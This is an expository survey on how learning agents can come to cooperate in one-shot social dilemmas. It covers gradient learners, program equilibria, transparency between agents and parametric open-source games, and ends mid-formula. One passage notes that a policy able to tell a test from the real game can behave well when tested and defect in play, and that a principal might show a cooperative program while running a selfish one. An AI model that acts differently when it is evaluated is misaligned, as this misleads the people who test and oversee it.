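# Learning to cooperate in one-shot social dilemmas when agents see little of each other

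## The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and the learners that play it

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation ran an experiment with the game in early 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners deciding whether to confess. The game has since become the standard model of a social dilemma, a situation in which each party's best choice is bad for the group.

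The arithmetic is easier to see in a second story, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), than in the prison story. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one; Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each must decide whether to give their cap to the other (cooperate) or keep it (defect). Suppose each player values their own cap at 1 and the other's at G, where G is greater than 1. The table lists Bill's payoff first and Rose's second, with the values for G = 3 in brackets.

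| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| Bill cooperates | G, G (3, 3) | 0, G + 1 (0, 4) |
| Bill defects | G + 1, 0 (4, 0) | 1, 1 (1, 1) |

Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, use exactly these payoffs. Their convenience is that each player's payoff splits into two parts that do not interact. Write c₁ and c₂ for the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 cooperate. Player 1 then expects

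(1 − c₁) + G × c₂.

The first part depends only on player 1 and the second only on player 2.

### Best response and equilibrium

A best response is a choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by the other player. When G = 3 and Rose gives her cap away, Bill gets 3 by giving and 4 by keeping. If Rose keeps hers, Bill gets 0 by giving and 1 by keeping. Keeping is the best response in both cases, by a margin of 1, so game theorists call defection a dominant choice. Randomising doesn't help Bill either, because each percentage point he adds to his probability of cooperating lowers his expected payoff by 0.01.

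A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switched alone would lower their payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, since switching alone would raise a player's payoff from 3 to 4. There are no other equilibria, because a player who cooperates with any positive probability could gain by lowering it.

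The size of G has no bearing on any of this. Raising it from 3 to 100 makes mutual defection enormously wasteful, and the gain from defecting is still exactly 1. (In other versions of the dilemma the gain can vary with the other player's action, but it is always positive.)

### Naive gradient learning

That argument applies to players who reason about their payoffs. A learning program may not reason this way, so the behavior it ends up with depends on its learning rule.

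A policy is the rule that chooses an action. In machine learning, it is usually a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A neural network can have billions of parameters, but *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) uses a policy with only one, θ. When this policy has no information about the opponent, it cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 50% at θ = 0, about 95% at θ = 3, and about 5% at θ = −3.

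Training means changing θ, and gradient ascent changes it in small steps. The learner works out how steeply its payoff rises or falls as θ increases, moves θ a little in the direction that raises the payoff, and repeats. With many parameters there is one such slope for each, and the list of slopes is the gradient. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, write the rule for what they call a naive learner as

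new θ₁ = old θ₁ + δ × (slope of player 1's payoff in θ₁, with θ₂ held at its current value),

where δ is the step size. Player 2 does the same with the roles swapped. Each learner's opponent is in fact changing as well, but nothing in the rule accounts for that.

When the payoff is (1 − c₁) + G × c₂, the term with G drops out of the slope because the other player's cooperation c₂ does not depend on θ₁. This leaves −1 times the slope of c₁. For the one-parameter policy this is −c₁(1 − c₁), which is −0.25 when the policy cooperates half the time and about −0.05 when it cooperates 95% of the time. It is negative for any c₁ between 0 and 1, so the learner lowers its cooperation at every step, from any starting point and against any opponent. Starting close to full cooperation only slows the decline, because c₁ changes little with θ₁ there. The same is true of a large network, where the change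 of parameters that raises the payoff fastest is also the one that lowers cooperation fastest.

Both learners end up worse off because each follows the slope of its own expected payoff at the same time. Suppose G = 3 and both cooperate half the time, so that each expects 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. If only one of them drops to 40%, it expects 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.1. But the other drops to 40% too, so each expects only 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8. They continue until neither cooperates and each gets 1.

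Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013) proved in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* that when two players with two actions each adjust their action probabilities directly by gradient ascent, their average payoffs always converge to those of some Nash equilibrium, even if their strategies cycle. With the payoffs above, the strategies don't cycle. Each player's slope is a constant −1, so both probabilities of cooperating fall at a constant rate to zero. At a step size of 0.1, a player who starts at one half gets there in five steps. Todorov and colleagues saw the same drift to defection when they ran selfish gradient ascent on policies that could not react to each other.

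In practice, a learner rarely knows the payoff formula. Reinforcement learning instead estimates the slope from the payoffs of games played, which adds noise but doesn't change the average direction.

Alternating best-response training, a second scheme common in this literature, differs mainly in that the two policies take turns. One trains against a frozen copy of the other until training can no longer improve its response, and then they swap roles. Oesterheld and colleagues use gradient ascent within each turn because finding an exact best response is usually intractable. If exact updates converge, the resulting pair of policies is an equilibrium, at least with respect to small changes. But exact updates may never converge (in Rock–Paper–Scissors, each new policy would beat the last), and approximate updates can converge to a pair that is not an equilibrium. The plain Prisoner's Dilemma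 avoids these difficulties because defection is the best response to every policy. With exact updates, both players defect once each has had a turn.

### Why the game has no second round

Repeated play is the best-known way out of the dilemma. When two players expect to meet again, each can punish defection or reward cooperation later, which can make cooperation worthwhile. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, and many others call this the "shadow of the future". The effect weakens as another meeting becomes less likely, and when the chance of one falls to zero, the game is one-shot again. Cooperation in a one-shot game must therefore depend on something other than future punishment or reward, and studying a single round isolates that other support. John Nash distinguished the two cases early on. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues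 play a hundred rounds, the pair did not defect in every round, and Nash replied that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single game. Training a policy on the one-shot game involves playing it thousands of times, but the policy never receives a record of earlier plays, so it cannot respond to a past defection.

Even repeating the game would not reliably lead naive learners to cooperate. Foerster and colleagues found that randomly initialised learners following the exact gradient mostly learn to defect in an infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, although reciprocal strategies were available to them. Language models start out more cooperative, but they can also learn to play greedily. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used standard reinforcement learning to train several open models, each agent on its own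 reward, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and two games about dividing goods. Average rewards fell to the level of greedy play in all three. Wolfe and Plotkin found an exception when they simulated 2,500 gradient learners in a repeated game. The learners defected unconditionally when they all learned at the same speed, but developed a stable and forgiving form of reciprocity when their speeds varied enough. That reciprocity depends on repeated rounds, so the result does not carry over to a single game.

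### Principals, policies and what the policies can see

The derivation of defection assumed one thing about the opponent, that c₂ does not change when player 1 changes. Without this assumption, the conclusion no longer follows.

Suppose two principals, who may be people or organisations, each pick or train a policy to play on their behalf and receive the payoff it earns. Each policy gets some information about the other before it acts. The base game is still the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs, but the principals are playing a different game, in which each move is the choice of a policy. A principal who replaces a cooperative policy with a more selfish one changes what the other policy observes, and may therefore change how it acts.

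If principal 1 switches to a policy that cooperates 10 percentage points less, it gains 0.1, as before. But if the opposing policy reacts by cooperating r × 10 points less, principal 1 also loses G × r × 0.1. Defecting more therefore lowers principal 1's payoff when r is above 1/G, or above one third for G = 3. G now affects the incentive to defect, unlike in the plain game.

Philosophers still disagree about whether to cooperate with an exact copy of oneself. Some hold that I should cooperate because my copy and I are bound to do the same thing. Others hold that I should defect because my choice has no effect on my copy's. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this dispute by analysing the principals' choice of policies. A principal's choice does affect what the other policy observes, and ordinary game theory covers the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes conditional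 strategies as more convincing as designs for an agent than as intentions formed during play, since a player may have every reason to drop an intention when it is time to act.

How much the principals' game differs from the base game depends on what information the policies receive about each other. With no transparency, they receive nothing informative, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing an action. With full transparency, each policy receives the other's complete code or parameters, as in work on programs that read each other's source code. Partial transparency covers everything in between, such as the answers a policy gives to test questions or a single number measuring how different the two policies are.

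Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, put all of these into one family. In their model, each policy receives a belief about its opponent, which is a probability for each policy the opponent's principal might have submitted. A fixed map determines which belief each submitted policy produces. The model gives the base game if the map returns the same belief for every policy, and full transparency if the belief always assigns probability 1 to the true policy.

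Two of their results limit when cooperation is possible. First, mutual defection is an equilibrium whatever the map, because a policy that always defects ignores its input, and defecting is a best response to it. More information can add equilibria but cannot remove this one. Second, even accurate information about the opponent can fail to support cooperation. Suppose each principal can always find a substitute policy that looks the same to the opponent and plays whatever action the principal likes. Then the outcomes of the principals' pure equilibria (those in which neither principal randomises over policies) are exactly those of the base game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. For example, a policy that can tell a test from the real game can behave well in the test and defect in the game. To support cooperation, the information has to bear on how the policy will act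 in this game, and much of what agents might know about each other does not.

In practice, transparency is usually partial. Full transparency is rare because companies let others query their models without publishing the weights, but *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) points out that interacting agents already commonly run on the same model family. Knowing the family is not enough to tell a cooperator from a defector, however, if a principal can fine-tune a defector from the cooperator's base model.

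Even when the information is good enough, learners may not use it. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, let two learners predict each other's action in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma whose payoffs are the G = 3 payoffs multiplied by ten. Some of the policies available to them reward predicted cooperation and are hard to exploit, but naive gradient learners still ended in mutual defection. So for each kind of information, we need to ask both whether a cooperative equilibrium exists and whether simple learning will reach it.

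## Why it is hard to learn cooperation when agents see everything

When each policy receives the other's complete code, mutual cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma can be an equilibrium. Researchers have known of simple programs that achieve this since the 1980s, but those programs were written by hand. Learning such a program is hard for a neural network because the payoffs give it little guidance and the code it has to read is as large as the network itself.

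### The program game

The program game is the principals' game under full transparency. Each principal submits a program, which takes the other program's source code as input. Game theorists call the equilibria of this game program equilibria. According to van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), Howard introduced the idea in 1988 and Tennenholtz formalised it in *Program equilibrium* in 2004. However, McAfee had already described a cooperative program of this kind in 1984.

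The definition needs a rule for programs that never halt, since two programs that run each other could go on forever. Duclaux and colleagues admit only programs that halt against every permitted opponent. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) also allows a default, such as counting a program that never halts as a defector. Some programs need their own source code as well as the opponent's, but this is a minor problem because a programmer can write a program that reproduces its own text (a quine).

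### Programs that cooperate

The oldest cooperative program cooperates if the text of the opponent's program is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* notes that McAfee, Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz all describe it. If both principals submit this exact-match program and G = 3, each gets 3. If one principal submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the principal who switched gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Neither principal gains by switching, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium.

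The weakness is that any difference counts, even an extra space or a renamed variable. This prevents a gradient learner from finding its way to cooperation. Suppose the learner is a network with 100 parameters, and the opponent cooperates only with one particular setting of them. At that setting the learner gets 3. Everywhere else the opponent defects and the learner gets 1 − c₁, where c₁ is its own probability of cooperating, so the gradient points towards defection, as it does in the plain game. A network that matches in 99 parameters and misses the last by a billionth earns no more than a random one. The learner is also unlikely to find the right setting by chance, because 100 parameters of 32 bits each have about 10^963 possible settings. Even a learner that started on the right setting would probably leave it, because the usual software for computing gradients assigns a yes-or-no test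 a gradient of zero, which leaves only the gain from defecting.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) replaced the comparison of texts with simulation. The program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise it passes its own code to the opponent's program, runs that program, and copies the resulting action. When two such programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. Each simulation has probability ε of ending the chain, so with ε = 0.01 the chain has about 100 links on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and every program above it copies that action, so both players cooperate with probability 1.

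To see why this is an equilibrium, suppose one principal submits some other program, which cooperates with probability c against the simulating program. The simulating program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, and the deviating principal expects

(1 − c) + G × (ε + (1 − ε)c).

This payoff rises with c whenever G(1 − ε) is greater than 1, which for G = 3 means any ε below two thirds. With ε = 0.01, a permanent defector gets 1.03 and a full cooperator gets 3, the most any program can earn. The opponent doesn't have to be a copy, as long as it cooperates.

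*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) developed the approach in which a program searches for proofs about its opponent. Its best-known program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Critch later gave a version for computers with limited resources, which tries every proof up to some length k and defects if none of them shows that the opponent will cooperate.

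This program cooperates with a copy of itself, even though each copy cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let P be the statement "the two copies cooperate with each other". If P has a proof, both copies will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can prove this implication from the code alone. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, and both copies find it and cooperate. The argument is more delicate when proof length is limited, but Critch showed that it still works when k is large enough.

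The pair is an equilibrium. A principal could get more than 3 only by defecting while the opponent cooperates, and the proof-searching program never cooperates with a program that will defect, because a sound proof system proves only true statements.

The table lists what a principal gets, with G = 3, from submitting each of three programs against each kind of opponent.

| Opponent's program | Always defect | Always cooperate | A copy of the opponent |
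|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Simulating, ε = 0.01 | 1.03 | 3 | 3 |
| Proof-searching | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A gradient learner would learn to cooperate with a ready-made simulating program, because each extra percentage point of cooperation raises its payoff by about 0.02 in the formula above. But it would have no reason to learn to simulate, because always cooperating earns the same 3. If the other program is also learning, it can then defect against this unconditional cooperator and get 4. The equilibrium depends on both programs responding to each other, and the payoffs give learners little incentive to do so. Hutter's naive learners could predict each other from the start and still ended up defecting.

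A general neural network would also have to learn how to simulate, which means working out what a network with an arbitrary list of weights would do. A network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of arithmetic per decision. Simulating an equally large opponent takes at least that much additional arithmetic, and more if the opponent is simulating too. At best, such a network could learn a shortcut that predicts the opponent's action without running the opponent's network.

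Proof search is even less suited to learning in small steps. A proof with one wrong line proves nothing, and the two copies defect whenever k is below the required length, so raising k a little changes no payoff. Proof search also requires an opponent whose behaviour can be proved. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that no general procedure can verify the behaviour of arbitrary programs, and a large neural network is a hard case even when a proof exists. Even short programs can be hard to prove things about. Critch and colleagues could not settle what the proof-searching program does against a close relative that cooperates unless it can prove the opponent will defect, and Duclaux and colleagues resolved the question only in 2026.

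### Too many equilibria

Even if learning could find program equilibria, there would be a great many to choose from. By the folk theorem for program games, which Rubinstein and Tennenholtz each proved in some form, every outcome that gives each player at least the payoff it can guarantee itself can be reached in some program equilibrium.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting, and the other player can hold it to 1 by defecting too. With cooperation probabilities c₁ and c₂, the theorem therefore covers every pair for which

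(1 − c₁) + G × c₂ ≥ 1 and (1 − c₂) + G × c₁ ≥ 1.

These conditions simplify to c₁ ≤ G × c₂ and c₂ ≤ G × c₁, which means that neither player cooperates more than G times as often as the other. For G = 3, two thirds of all possible pairs satisfy both conditions, and the share rises towards 100% as G grows.

Many of these outcomes are unequal. Suppose player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates 40% of the time. With G = 3, player 1 gets 1.2 and player 2 gets 3.6. This is an equilibrium if both principals submit the same program: "If the opponent's program is identical to this one, cooperate as player 1, or cooperate with probability 40% as player 2. Otherwise defect." Player 1's principal may dislike this arrangement, but any other program would earn at most 1.

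The construction is an exact-match program with a different deal written into it, and a similar program can be written for every deal the theorem allows. Two such programs with different deals don't match, so they defect against each other. If one principal submits the 40% program and the other submits a program that calls for both sides to cooperate fully, each gets 1, although either program would have worked well against a copy of itself. Game theorists call this an equilibrium selection problem. Two learners that train separately and can't agree on a deal beforehand have little reason to solve it the same way.

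In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no program equilibrium is worse for any player than mutual defection. But in other games, according to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, full transparency can add equilibria that are much worse for some or all players than those of the base game.

Allowing only programs that simulate their opponents narrows the choice of equilibria somewhat. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) proves that such programs can't support every equilibrium the folk theorem allows unless they share a source of random numbers. Even without one, the programs it introduces support a much wider range of equilibria than Oesterheld's earlier programs, so the problem of choosing among equilibria remains.

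### Few agents can see everything

Full transparency requires more than publishing a model's weights, because a deployed agent's behavior usually also depends on its instructions, tools and surrounding software. Each principal also needs some assurance that the program it inspects is the one that will play. Otherwise, another principal could show a cooperative program and run a selfish one.

Duclaux and colleagues count software, model weights, company bylaws and constitutions as programs in this sense. Bylaws and constitutions are probably the more natural examples, since they are often public and hard to change quickly. Neural networks that act for competing firms are much less likely to qualify, and they are the agents for which gradient learning matters.

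### Reading a network as large as oneself

Even where principals do publish everything, the input is awkwardly large. Suppose both policies are fully connected networks, in which every unit of a layer has its own weight for every input to that layer. Each policy has P parameters in total and h units in its first layer. If a policy takes all P of the opponent's parameters as raw input, its first layer alone needs

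P × h weights.

For any h above 1, the first layer alone has more than the P parameters that the whole network is supposed to have. With h = 1, it uses all P parameters and leaves none for the other layers.

A fully connected network can still take all the weights of a smaller network as input, but two such networks can't do this to each other. For example, a policy with three hidden layers of 256 units, a common size in small experiments, has 131,072 weights between its hidden layers, not counting those for inputs and outputs. A second policy that feeds all of these into 256 units needs about 33.6 million weights in its first layer. To take those as input in turn, the first policy would need about 8.6 billion. Each further round multiplies the size by 256.

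Compression would shorten the input. If something reduced the opponent's parameters to a summary of 128 numbers, a first layer of 256 units would need only 32,768 weights to read it. But if the compressor is part of the policy, its own weights count towards P and the opponent has to read them too. A fixed compressor outside both policies avoids this, provided that its summary preserves what matters about the opponent's behaviour. (A single difference score is an extreme case of such a summary.)

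Weight sharing also avoids the size problem. A network can cut the opponent's parameters into blocks and apply the same weights to every block, as image networks do with patches of a picture. Mapping blocks of 1,000 parameters to 256 units takes 256,000 weights, however large P is. So the size argument rules out plain fully connected networks, but not mutual reading altogether. Reading in blocks still takes a lot of computation, though. A model with three billion parameters that read an equally large opponent in blocks of 1,000 would have to process three million blocks before making one decision.

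A network's weights are also hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues call feeding one network's weights to another "computationally prohibitive and semantically ill-defined", partly because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. If we reorder the units in a hidden layer and move their connections with them, the network acts exactly as before. A layer of 256 units has more than 10^500 orderings. A policy that reads weights has to learn that these are all the same opponent, while an exact-match program would defect against every ordering but one. Lin and colleagues avoided the problem by having language models write policies as ordinary source code.

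### What networks can now learn from weights

In 2023, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* reported no known case in which general-purpose models such as neural networks had learned successfully under full transparency. As of December 2026, there is still no published case of two neural networks learning to cooperate in a one-shot dilemma by reading each other's raw weights. However, the ability of large language models to read the weights of small networks has quickly improved.

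The closest experiment with game-playing policies, *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), gave discouraging results. It compared several ways of describing a policy to a learner, using two small versions of poker and policies with three hidden layers of 256 units. The first test used a linear model to predict a policy's average payoff against a random opponent. In Kuhn poker, the simpler game, predictions from the raw weights had an error 17% larger than always guessing the average across policies. Weights compressed by an autoencoder, a network trained to turn data into a short code and rebuild it, did no better than that guess. A table of the policy's action probabilities cut the error by 72%, and records of its play cut it by about as much.

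A linear predictor may be too crude to get much out of raw weights, but Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to respond to whichever policy it was shown. This is closer to what a player in the program game has to do. In Kuhn poker, the responder earned 0.253 when it received the opponent's raw weights and 0.256 when it received random numbers instead. A perfect responder would have earned 0.497. Compressed weights gave a small gain in Kuhn poker, well within the variation between runs, and a loss in the larger game, Leduc poker. Both games are zero-sum, so the players have no reason to cooperate, and Wang and colleagues describe their methods as very basic. Still, the responder would have earned more by using the weights well, and it did not learn to do so.

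Much larger readers with more direct teaching get better results. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter language model that learned to take blocks of another network's weights as input, along with a question in English. It saw a new target network at every training step, so it couldn't memorise the answers. It reached 99.0% accuracy on unseen small transformers. This took a four-stage curriculum that began with artificial matrix-vector multiplication exercises, and the final method broke each computation into steps. The model also learned from correct answers, whereas a policy in the program game gets only a payoff, which carries much less information about whether it has read its opponent correctly.

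Some of the latest general-purpose models can read weights without any such training. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network and no tools, and it correctly identified the game as Breakout. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the test with four networks, three times each, and Astra named the right game all 12 times. When they shuffled the weights, its answers fell to chance. But they found that Astra relied mostly on the input layer, which records where each kind of object appears on the board. They also designed three new games, and there Astra could tell how the board was arranged but got few of the rules right, for instance the effect of each action. A conditional cooperator would need more than the arrangement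 of the board, because it has to know what its opponent will do.

Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, tested whether a language model can tell from a policy's weights how it will behave. The policies were networks of 1,218 weights that play repeated games and respond to the other player's previous actions. Crayton gave a mid-size open language model a network's weights and asked it to predict the network's action after each of 15 histories of play. It got all 15 right in 34 of 36 replies. In another task, it reconstructed the network's whole strategy in 62 of 66 replies, including all 18 that concerned networks trained by gradient descent. So, at this scale, a language model can work out from a policy's weights how it will respond to a cooperator or a defector.

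That is most of what a one-sided conditional cooperator needs, but this setup differs from the program game in two large ways. The first is scale. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Liu and Yang found that Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably without tools, but did worse at 3,457 weights. The second is that only the language model reads the other player's weights. Crayton's networks respond to past actions and have no access to the language model's weights. If they did, they would have to read a model vastly larger than themselves.

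Crayton's results also show that finding a good conditional policy can be much harder than recognising one. A separate task was to find a network that plays optimally against a mixed population of opponents. An evolutionary search over the network's 1,218 weights, with 10,000 exact evaluations, typically closed only about 17% of the gap between the best unconditional action and the optimum. The language model reached the optimum on all 20 problems when it could describe its policy as a small state machine for software to convert into weights. Evolutionary search uses less information than gradient ascent, so this isn't a direct test of gradient learners. But the search had a fixed target, whereas two policies that are learning to read each other both keep changing.

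The one-parameter policies of Todorov and colleagues avoid the size problem, but gradient ascent did not reliably find cooperation when the players had to learn from scratch how to read each other's parameter.

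## Gradient ascent when each agent's behaviour depends on the other's parameters

A designer can make each agent's behaviour depend on the other's parameters, so that the agents don't have to learn to read each other. Todorov and colleagues give each player a single parameter and a fixed formula that determines its behaviour from both players' parameters. Ordinary selfish gradient ascent can then lead to cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, if the dependence is strong enough and the players start with suitable parameters.

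### One parameter each

In the simplest version of these parametric open-source games, the two players cooperate with probabilities

p₁ = σ(θ₁ + γθ₂) and p₂ = σ(θ₂ + γθ₁).

The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the S-shaped curve used by the one-parameter policy in the first section. The policy here adds a coupling γ, which sets how strongly each player's behaviour depends on the other's parameter. When γ = 0, neither player responds to the other. For example, with θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 2, player 1 cooperates 50% of the time if γ = 0 and 73% of the time if γ = 0.5.

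The players learn θ₁ and θ₂ by naive gradient ascent, while γ stays fixed. Each still treats the other's parameter as constant, but player 2's behaviour now depends on θ₁ as well as θ₂, so it can change even when θ₂ doesn't.

### The coupling threshold

Suppose player 1 raises θ₁ by a tiny amount. Its own cooperation rises by p₁(1 − p₁) times that amount, and player 2's rises by γp₂(1 − p₂) times that amount. With the payoffs used here, player 1 loses 1 for each unit of its own cooperation and gains G for each unit of the other's, so the slope of its payoff is

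−p₁(1 − p₁) + γG × p₂(1 − p₂).

If the two players cooperate equally often, with probability p, this simplifies to p(1 − p)(γG − 1). The slope is positive when γ is above 1/G (one third for G = 3), as in the first section's example of a policy that reacts to its opponent. At p = 50% and G = 3, a coupling of γ = 0.2 gives a slope of −0.1, so both players learn to cooperate less. With γ = 0.5 the slope is +0.125, and the same selfish rule leads both to cooperate more.

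Todorov and colleagues derive the threshold for any symmetric game with two actions. Let R be a player's payoff when both cooperate, P when both defect, T when it defects against a cooperator, and S when it cooperates against a defector. At the midpoint, where θ₁ = θ₂ = 0 and both cooperate half the time, the slope is

⅛ × [(R + S − T − P) + γ(R + T − S − P)].

The first bracket is the direct effect of cooperating more and the second is the effect of the other player's response. Provided that R + T − P − S is positive, the slope changes sign at

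γ* = (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S).

With R = G, S = 0, T = G + 1 and P = 1, the numerator is 2 and the denominator is 2G, so γ* = 1/G.

The same threshold appears in models with different mechanisms. Van Cleve and Akçay (2012), in *Pathways to social evolution*, study animals that meet many times, copy the partner's last action with probability ρ, and otherwise follow an inherited preference. When the animals are unrelated and equally responsive, selection favours cooperators if the ratio of benefit to cost, which is G here, exceeds 1/ρ. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, an agent considering a change of strategy believes that the other will make the same change with probability b. Applied to the payoffs used here, its definition of equilibrium allows mutual cooperation when b is at least 1/G. Unlike γ, which describes an actual response, b is only a belief.

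### Why the result is local

With the payoffs used here, the threshold for equal players is 1/G at every level of cooperation. In most games, it varies with the level of cooperation. The table lists the four games in which Todorov and colleagues tested their formula. For each game, it gives the coupling that equal players need at the midpoint and, from the same derivation, close to full defection and full cooperation. A negative number means that they need no coupling.

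| Game | R, S, T, P | At the midpoint (γ*) | Near full defection | Near full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 3, 0, 2, 1 | 0 | 1 | −1/3 |
| Chicken | 3, 1, 5, 0 | 1/7 | −1/5 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 0, 5, 1 | 3/7 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Harsh Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 0, 6, 2 | 5/7 | 1/2 | 1 |

(In Stag Hunt each player does best by matching the other's action, and in Chicken by doing the opposite.) In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma in the table, a coupling of 0.5 is above 3/7, so equal learners at the midpoint start to cooperate more. The coupling they need rises to 2/3 near full cooperation, so they stall when both cooperate two thirds of the time.

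In the experiment, Todorov and colleagues tried 100 values of γ between 0 and 1.5 in each game, with 20 random starts near the midpoint for each value. In all four games, the first γ at which average cooperation ended above 50% closely matched γ*. This confirms the formula, but it mainly tests the initial direction of learning. The runs had 600 steps with a step size of 0.01, which doesn't take learners far when the slope is small. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with γ = 0.5, equal learners would get from 50% to only about 60% cooperation in that time.

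Learning can also go wrong when the parameters differ, even with the convenient payoffs. The slope above is then positive for player 1 only if

γ > (1/G) × p₁(1 − p₁)/[p₂(1 − p₂)].

The quantity p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50% and shrinks towards zero as p nears 0% or 100%, where the sigmoid curve is flat. A player close to full cooperation therefore hardly responds to anything, which gives the other player a reason to defect.

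When G = 3 and γ = 0.5, well above the threshold of one third, players who start at θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = 0 cooperate 62% and 56% of the time. Both parameters rise at first, but once player 1 cooperates about 87% of the time and player 2 about 78%, player 2's slope turns negative because player 1 now responds too weakly to make further cooperation worthwhile. Player 1's slope stays positive because player 2 is on a steeper part of the curve and still responds. If both parameters must stay between −5 and 5, as in most of Todorov and colleagues' experiments, learning ends with player 1 cooperating about 93% of the time and player 2 about 10%. Player 1 gets 0.37, worse than mutual defection, and player 2 gets 3.70.

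A coupling of 1 or more prevents this kind of split. At γ = 1 the two formulas are identical, so both players always cooperate equally often. Above 1, the player with the higher parameter cooperates less, and once both cooperate more than half the time, learning narrows the gap between their parameters. This probably helps explain why Todorov and colleagues' main demonstration worked from varied starting parameters. It used the Prisoner's Dilemma in the table with γ = 1.5 and ten starts, each with both parameters between −2.5 and 2.5. The learners moved towards full cooperation with the coupling and towards defection without it.

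### Checking whether the end point is an equilibrium

In the lopsided outcome above, player 1 could raise its payoff from 0.37 to about 1 by jumping to θ₁ = −5. It stays where it is because gradient ascent follows only the local slope, which points away from −5. Mazumdar and Ratliff (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, show more generally that gradient learners can settle on points that are not Nash equilibria, and that they almost never reach some Nash equilibria.

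So Todorov and colleagues check end points separately. Learning in their model often pushes both parameters to the upper limit, so the natural candidate for an equilibrium is θ₁ = θ₂ = 5. They hold one player's parameter at 5 and compute that player's opponent's payoff at 1,000 values of the opponent's parameter between −5 and 5. If the payoff is highest at 5, and the same holds with the roles swapped, the point is an equilibrium. A payoff that never falls as the parameter rises from −5 to 5 is sufficient, but the slope at the end point alone is not enough to tell.

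In the Prisoner's Dilemma in the table, the point passes at γ = 1.5 but fails at γ = 0.7, although 0.7 is above every threshold listed for that game. At γ = 0.7, a player that lowers its parameter from 5 to −4.5 then cooperates only 27% of the time. The opponent, which started far along the flat part of its curve, still cooperates 86% of the time, so the deviating player gets about 3.95 instead of 3.

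The gap between the two conditions is just as wide with the payoffs used here. For G = 3 and the same limits, full cooperation fails the equilibrium test at γ = 0.80 and passes it at γ = 0.85. Mutual cooperation therefore becomes an equilibrium only when the coupling is more than twice the one third needed to turn learning towards it.

### A response that players cannot switch off

Passing the test is less impressive than it sounds, because the players can choose only from the policies the formula provides. With γ = 1.5, each player's behaviour depends more on the other's parameter than on its own. Suppose both parameters are at 5 and player 1 lowers its own to −5, the most selfish setting available. Player 1 still cooperates 92% of the time, because the opponent's 5 adds 7.5 to player 1's score, while player 2's cooperation falls to 8%. Player 1's attempt to defect has mostly made the other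 player defect, so with G = 3, player 1 gets 0.30 instead of 3.

Mutual defection is not an equilibrium. If both parameters are at −5 and player 1 changes its own to 5, player 2 cooperates 92% of the time and player 1 only 8%, so player 1 gets 3.70 instead of 1.

This could not happen in the program games of Duclaux and colleagues, where a principal may always submit a constant program, such as one that always defects. Todorov and colleagues' formula allows a constant program only when γ is zero. A principal who could submit one would do so, because against an opponent at θ₂ = 5 and γ = 1.5, a program that always defected but still displayed a parameter of 5 would get 4.

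The threshold is how strongly policies must respond to each other before selfish learning moves towards cooperation. It doesn't explain why a self-interested principal would choose a policy that responds.

### Letting the players learn the coupling

The neural version comes closer to that question, because it makes the response itself adjustable. Player 1 cooperates with probability

p₁ = σ(αθ₁ + βθ₂ + h),

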